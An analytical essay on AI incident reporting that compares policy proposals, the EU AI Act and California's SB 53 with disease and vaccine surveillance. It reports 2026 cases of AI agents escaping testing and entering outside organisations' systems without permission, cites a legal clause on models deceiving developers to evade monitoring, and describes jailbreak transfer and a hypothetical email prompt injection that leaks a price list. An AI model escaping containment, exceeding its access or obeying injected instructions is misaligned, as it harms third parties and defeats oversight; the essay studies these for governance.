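Most proposals for AI reporting systems start from fields other than disease surveillance. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, adapts coordinated vulnerability disclosure. "Finders", such as a company's testers, would report a dangerous capability to a government coordinator, which would alert "defenders" who could act on it. The longer report behind the memo, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*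 (2024), describes the aim as giving defenders as much time as possible. The coordinator would need 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. Most early reports would come from five to ten companies, which would leave out details of a model's design and training that thieves might want.

This template works well for jailbreaks, because a developer can fix one before anyone publishes it. It works less well for dangerous capabilities. If a government learns that an AI model could help someone design a dangerous virus, it can ask the developer to restrict access, but it has no patch to give hospitals.

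*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), also written for the Federation, proposed a voluntary hub at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets standards but does not punish companies. The proposal drew on the public catalogue of software flaws, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the system through which pilots report safety problems to NASA instead of their regulator. Those who shared an anonymous version of their reports would get fuller or earlier access to everyone else's. Hermann Biggs made a similar bargain with New York's doctors when he tested their patients' samples for free.

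Two proposals from 2026 recommend a fusion centre, an office that combines intelligence from several sources. *After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, would give this job to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. That office would work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models and has better contacts with companies than it does.

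*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) uses a dispute from June 2026 to argue for a fusion centre. On 12 June the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic said the trigger was a narrow jailbreak that did not work generally, and it restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman thinks the two sides lacked a shared set of facts and had to improvise the rules. She expects biological threats to be even harder to handle, because government and industry have no established channel for them and much of what the government knows about hostile states is secret.

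A fusion centre could tell a developer that a foreign weapons programme was using its model, something other developers probably would not know. But it would put an intelligence agency at the centre of the system. Singer wanted a CDC for cybersecurity partly because companies did not trust such agencies, and Hersman herself describes trust between government and AI companies as low.

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a system based on those used in nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a powerful AI model, a developer would have to write a structured argument that it did not threaten national security. Any later event that weakened a claim in the argument would count as an incident, even if nobody was hurt, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it. A government agency could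 then investigate and order changes at every relevant company. Ortega admits that developers would have a reason to make as few claims as possible, and suggests that the agency could review each argument before release.

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, contains the proposal closest to disease surveillance. It recommends adverse event reporting, which collects accounts of harm from products already in use, such as the side effects of drugs. Developers would have to report the most serious events, and users could report others voluntarily.

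Gailmard and colleagues name the CDC as one of four agencies whose systems could serve as blueprints. They describe CDC systems that monitor vaccine safety, so they are borrowing from its work on products rather than its work on contagious disease. The two Federation memos and the one by Rosen and Covino don't mention the CDC. One of Ortega's examples is a programme that the CDC helps to run, but the CDC's role there is to regulate laboratories that hold dangerous germs and toxins.

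Vaccine safety is a better comparison than measles for many AI failures, because the harm starts with a product that has an identifiable manufacturer. By July 1999, a reporting system for vaccines had received 15 reports of a bowel obstruction in infants who had been given a new rotavirus vaccine. The CDC recommended suspending its use, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. The reports gave officials a reason to investigate, but researchers had to compare vaccinated and unvaccinated children to learn how often the vaccine caused the obstruction.

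### What developers must report

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that this duty does not cover businesses that only use those models. The Act has a separate reporting duty for suppliers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

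*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains that under the Act, an incident is serious only if it leads to certain kinds of harm, including a death, serious damage to health or property, a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Near misses do not count. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, including five days if a model causes a serious cybersecurity breach.

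In California, a law known as SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition covers:

- death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
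- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and does not happen in a test designed to provoke it

Only the deception clause clearly applies before anyone has come to harm. New York's RAISE Act will use the same definition from 2027.

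California's emergency office must also publish an annual summary of the reports without naming companies. Omitting the names may not protect companies much. If the summary describes one incident and only a few companies develop such models, journalists will probably identify the company.

### The agents that left their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and entered the systems of three outside organisations without permission (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

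Each developer was the source of an incident and held much of the evidence about it, whereas a doctor who reports a case of disease has seldom caused it. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs in the weeks before the breach. A duty to report what it knew would not have helped before it understood those signs.

Hugging Face also had evidence of the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave, reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because they had been used in the attack. A centre that had received early reports from both companies might have made the connection sooner. Texas gets a similar benefit from asking both doctors and laboratories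 to report measles.

California's definition would probably not have required a report. Nobody was killed or injured, so the duty would have depended on whether the agents had deceived their developer and how far this increased the risk of a catastrophe. It is also unclear whether Europe would have required one, because the Act exempts research and lawyers dispute whether it covers an escape during testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raised this question.

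The Commission is pursuing the matter anyway. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies gave it documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the Commission's requests to leading developers covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". In early December a spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. The Commission may argue that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research, and it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

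Another developer might conclude that it is safer to say nothing. That depends on whether someone else would reveal the incident, as it does for a firm hit by ransomware. OpenAI could not have counted on secrecy, because Hugging Face had its own evidence of an attack. But if a developer caught an escaped agent before it reached anyone else, no outsider would have evidence of the escape.

Ortega notes that biological laboratories must tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if a genetically engineered organism escapes containment, even if it never came close to making anyone ill. A similar rule for AI would make any escape reportable, so nobody would first have to decide whether the harm was serious. Ortega's own scheme would have missed the 2026 incidents because it covers only models that the public can use. This gap is significant because, as Rosen and Covino point out, developers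 typically use their most advanced models internally before releasing them, if they release them at all.

### Six developers and millions of deployments

The second premise, that people can define events and count them, has very different implications for developers and for the people who use their models. Even if each of the Forum's six members had a 39% chance of an agent escaping in a particular year, there would be about one chance in 20 that none escaped (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). A year without escapes would therefore be weak evidence that the companies were careful. An inspector who spent a week at each company, examining its test environments and reading its logs, would learn far more. The government uses inspectors to oversee nuclear plants. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stationed at least two at every plant.

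Statistics become useful once agents work in millions of places. If the true risk of an incident were three in a million per task, agents would complete a million tasks without an incident only about one time in 20. This calculation assumes that failures are independent. Copies of the same model may all fail when they meet the same unusual instruction, so many incidents could occur at once after a long period without any.

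A count also needs a denominator, such as the number of tasks agents complete. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that without usage figures, adverse event reports cannot show how large a risk is. Developers have those figures for models they run on their own servers, so a statistics bureau could ask a few companies for totals instead of surveying thousands of firms.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tried to calculate rates from public information. Their main source was the AI Incident Database, a voluntary collection based largely on news reports, which held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025. They studied self-driving cars because California requires companies testing them to report collisions and miles driven. Miles driven are a good denominator, but the database contained only 75 self-driving car incidents from more than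 ten years, and they appeared an average of 170 days late.

Nobody knows how many people make deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio, so Abraham and colleagues used the popularity of eight software projects among programmers as a substitute for that number. This is a weak measure, because a fraudster can make thousands of fakes with one program, while a curious programmer may make none.

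One paper concludes that statistical models cannot determine the risk alone, and suggests that experts use the data to place each kind of harm in one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through rapid expansion to "rare and mitigated". Health officials made similar judgements from incomplete data during the COVID-19 pandemic. A government could use the phases to decide which problems need attention first, but two expert panels might disagree about where one phase ends and the next begins.

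Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether one failure that recurs across many deployments is one incident or many. When a contaminated batch of food makes 300 people ill, epidemiologists record one outbreak and 300 cases. If an update to a model led agents at 300 firms to delete files, a bureau could likewise record one failure and 300 affected firms. Recording a single failure would help the developer find the cause, and the number of firms would show how much harm it had done.

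### Sharing and repairing AI flaws

The first premise, that each organisation's risk depends on others, holds strongly for AI. Many firms use the same few models, so they share a supplier, as SolarWinds customers did. Developers also share some weaknesses. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues created jailbreaks using freely available models and tried them on commercial ones. At best, the jailbreaks worked for a little under half of the harmful requests put to OpenAI's GPT-4, but for only about 2% of those put to Anthropic's Claude 2. A report from one developer may therefore be very useful to a second and nearly useless to a third.

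If one developer closes a criminal group's accounts, the group can also open new ones with another, unless the first developer tells its competitors what to look for. The most useful evidence may be the group's conversations with the model, which can also contain victims' personal details. The fourth premise, that a centre can protect what it receives, is therefore as hard to satisfy here as for emails and network logs.

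Users will have to report some incidents themselves. Suppose the furniture maker lets an AI agent answer suppliers' emails, and a hidden instruction in one email tricks it into sending out a confidential price list. The developer's records may show only that the agent answered an email. Research cited by Sidhu and colleagues found that people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services. Those incidents were not necessarily dangerous, but the figure is a reason to give customers an easy way to report problems. Their reports would also provide evidence that doesn't depend on the developer, which would help with the third premise, that those who see an event will report it.

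The fifth premise, that sharing helps defenders more than attackers, depends on the kind of information. Anyone who reads a working jailbreak can copy it without writing attack code. It therefore makes sense for developers to share jailbreaks privately, test their own models against them, and publish the details only after fixing the flaw, if at all. Publishing annual incident rates carries little of this risk. Information about dangerous capabilities is the hardest to handle because society may need years to prepare, as it does for the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping secret.

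AI developers are well placed to satisfy the sixth premise, that someone can turn reports into protection, because they can block an account, add a filter or withdraw a model without waiting for customers to act. Withdrawing a model disrupts customers, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026 when they lost two models for more than two weeks. The furniture maker would still have to decide for itself which files its agent may open.

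Some developers release models that anyone can download and run on their own computer. These developers cannot see how people use the copies, close a criminal's account or recall a model that turns out to be dangerous. Reports about such models would have to come from victims, researchers and the companies that rent out computing power. The reports would often be most useful to those who could defend against the misuse, such as banks facing a new kind of fraud.
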